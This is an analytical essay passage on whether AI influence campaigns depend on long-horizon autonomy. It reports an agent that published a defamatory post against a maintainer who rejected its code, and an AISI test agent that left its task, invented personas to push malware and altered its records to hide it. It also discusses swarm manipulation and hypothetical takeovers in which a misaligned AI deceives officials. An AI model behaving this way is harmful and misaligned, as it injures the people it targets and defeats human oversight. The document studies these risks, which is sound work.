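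The agent researched Shambaugh and published an angry blog post of about 1,100 words. It posted a link to it under the rejected code with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted on Willison's blog). Shambaugh said he was the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", meaning that the agent attacked his reputation to get its code into software that other people rely on.

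Six days later the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, set its own reminders and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication and, when criticism followed, only told the agent to act more professionally.

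A file called SOUL.md set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but nothing about attacking critics. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared, so the agent may have written some of the instructions that led to the attack.

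Shambaugh weighed three explanations:

| Explanation | His odds | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | It worked day and night for 59 hours, and produced long, researched posts faster than a person could |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent instructions at any time, and gave only a half-hearted apology |
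| A person wrote the post while posing as an AI | 5% | No such attack had happened before, and people often pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

The timing is good evidence that software wrote and published the post, but the operator could still have sent it a short message beforehand. The 75% figure therefore depends partly on the account of the anonymous operator, who has a reason to play down their own role. If that account is true, the operator supplied the job, the blog and at least some of the quarrelsome personality, and the agent chose the target, the method and the words.

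That took initiative but little planning. The target was the man who had just rejected the code. The agent published the post eight hours into its 59 hours of activity, later apologised, and attacked nobody else. It began each session afresh and relied on its files for memory. The agent tried to pressure a real person without spending days working towards one aim, so the incident fits poorly with a claim that ties such behaviour to long-horizon autonomy.

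The attack did not get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone. The attack had more effect on readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its post instead of his. This is a rough count of people who chose to comment and does not show how many changed their minds.

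Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. He thinks it worked because he already understood such agents, and he expected the next thousand targets to be less prepared. Yet even he could not control the story, as Ars Technica, a technology news site, quoted him using statements that an AI tool had invented, then withdrew the article.

### Fake identities in a British security test

In July 2026, another agent came much closer to planning a campaign. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had told AI agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent went onto the real internet and tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented identities to pressure them into approving the code. When someone challenged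 it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

Reuters (2026) identified the challenger as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to add to his résumé. Demir warned that an update to a network-scanning program contained hidden malware. The account that had submitted the update replied that it was safe. A second account, supposedly a German engineer named Lena Brandt, agreed and pressed the program's creator to accept the update. Demir told Reuters that their arguments made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He asked Anthropic's Claude to check his suspicions and held firm, and the creator rejected the update.

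This agent chose its targets, coordinated accounts and changed its approach after a setback, which is most of what the strongest case for the coupling claim describes. AISI had set the overall goal, but nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone.

However, AISI had created unusual conditions by allowing internet access and switching off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended task, although agents also went outside the task in runs with correct instructions. AISI could not tell whether the agent knew that the people were real. The behaviour was also uncommon. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

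The persuasion failed, but AISI thought it nearly succeeded in several cases, because an alert person stopped it rather than a technical barrier. The agent also left public notes inviting other agents to use its accounts, and later agents did.

The incident partly supports the detection version, since a test of technical skill exposed an attempt at manipulation. But AISI was not looking for manipulation, and its security team noticed only because the agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

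### AI swarms

The agent in AISI's test used a handful of invented people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) considers what thousands of them could do. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to people's responses, can work across platforms, and need minimal human oversight.

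The main danger they describe is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a swarm of apparently independent accounts could make a fringe view look popular in many communities at once. The swarm could test versions of a message on real users and spread whichever worked best. Detectors generally look for accounts that behave too much alike, so the swarm could evade them by giving each account its own slang and posting times. The swarm could also harass a journalist or politician until the target withdrew from public life, with each account adapting to the target's replies.

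Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims", and their evidence covers only the components of a swarm. Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies. Deepfakes and invented news outlets appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. None of these examples meets their definition of a swarm, so the claim that swarms will engineer consensus is a forecast.

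Schroeder and colleagues cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They take this partly as a sign of the limits of human staff, which AI could overcome. But posts from strangers may change few minds no matter who writes them. A swarm that held conversations and built relationships might do better, and this part of the forecast most needs testing.

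A swarm might still have a human leader. Schroeder and colleagues imagine a single adversary running thousands of personas, so a person would choose the aim and the AI would manage the personas. They also suggest that a large group of agents could develop its own norms and abandon the limits its operator had set, in which case its campaign might serve an aim that nobody had chosen.

### How autonomous models are now

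METR measures a model's autonomy by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated this measure for METR on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

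This fits METR's earlier estimate of almost five hours for the leading model in November 2025. At one doubling every 3.6 months, five hours becomes 40 in about 11 months. If long-horizon autonomy begins with tasks that take a skilled person days, models now have it for at least some kinds of work.

AI models are weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but such checking is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear.

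Everyday work may also be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real projects are messier than test tasks, and an influence campaign is likely to be messier still.

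AI is nevertheless speeding up its own development. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

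On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The threshold concerns the speed of research, so meeting it is not evidence of how persuasive the models are.

### Whether influence has followed autonomy

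Taken literally, the timing version of the coupling claim means only that dangerous influence won't occur before autonomous AI arrives, so nothing that happens afterward can refute it. Step 4 of the original argument is a stronger claim, because it ties the danger to the arrival of an AI that can plan. If that is right, influence planned by AI should now be growing.

There is little sign so far that campaigns planned by the AI itself have caused severe harm. People chose which cause to serve in all ten covert operations Anthropic and OpenAI described in August and September 2026. Of the two agents that acted on their own initiative, one wrote a hostile blog post and the other tried and failed to get malware approved. The agent that wrote the post ran on models from early 2026 or before, so the post is poor evidence that week-long autonomy caused the behaviour.

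It may be too early to see such campaigns, since models' time horizons reached a working week only recently, and a careful one could still be undetected. METR's longest horizons may also measure the wrong kind of work. A coding agent can run its program and see whether it works, but an agent trying to win a referendum may wait months for the result and still not know which message helped. Long-term persuasion is closer to the judgment-heavy tasks that models do badly.

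A defender of the coupling claim could therefore say that the kind of autonomy that matters has not yet arrived. This is a reasonable defence of the timing version, but it weakens the detection version. If a model can do a week of programming but not a week of persuasion, developers who use a threshold based on programming will get their warning at the wrong time.

### A misaligned AI with no human ally

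A misaligned AI has different aims from those its developers intended. If it sought power and nobody wanted it to succeed, it could still persuade people to help without telling them its goal.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that the AI would not need extraordinary powers of persuasion. It could choose ambitious people and help them take over a country. Lenin and Hitler each took over a country without AI. Most such people fail, so the AI would back many of them and shift its support to those who made progress. The essay suggests that the heads of AI companies would be obvious early targets, because their models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people.

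Backing many people makes the AI less dependent on luck but more likely to be exposed. Those people could compare notes or report the AI, and its developer might find the conversations in its records. Dictators also had parties and armies, which an AI would have to obtain through the people it backed.

One reader of the essay doubted that superhuman persuasion would come soon, because humans have had to persuade one another throughout their evolution and may already be much closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics. AI's victory over elite debaters weakens this objection for short text conversations, but is much weaker evidence about the power of a cult leader, who can isolate followers and control their lives for years.

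Another reader imagined a likeable AI, not necessarily a clever one, whose talented admirers did the hard work of gaining power for it, perhaps without being asked. GPT-4o's defenders are a mild precedent, although they wanted only to keep the model available. An AI that can attract such talented allies may need to plan only until it finds them, or may not need to plan at all.

### A trusted adviser

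An AI would not have to recruit strangers if powerful people already relied on it. Suppose a model has given a minister good advice for months, summarising documents and drafting briefings. It then falsely reports that one of her longest-serving advisers is working against her. When she asks for evidence to the contrary, it gives her the weakest it can find. Her staff confirm the story, but they also got it from the model.

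No single message in this example has to be brilliant. The minister believes the lie because the model has usually been right, and because officials who ignore such a useful adviser will fall behind those who listen to it. The model also controls much of what she reads, so she may never see a correction.

The main reply is that governments have always depended on biased experts. Technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and politicians trust them too much or too little. This leads to bad decisions, but it has not destroyed democracies. Developers would also have a strong reason to check their models' answers to the most important questions, such as whether AI is safe.

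That comparison is convincing as long as the minister can follow the reasoning and get an independent opinion. It is less convincing if the same model also advises her staff, her opponents and the journalists who cover her, because they could all share an error without anyone disagreeing. A rival company's model might expose the lie, unless it had the same bias or the two models colluded. And if decisions became too fast or too technical for people to understand, officials would have to defer to AI however persuasive it was.

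An AI must be able to pursue an aim for months and choose when to lie to carry out the planned lie about the adviser, but it needs neither ability to have a constant bias, such as always rating one kind of risk slightly too low.
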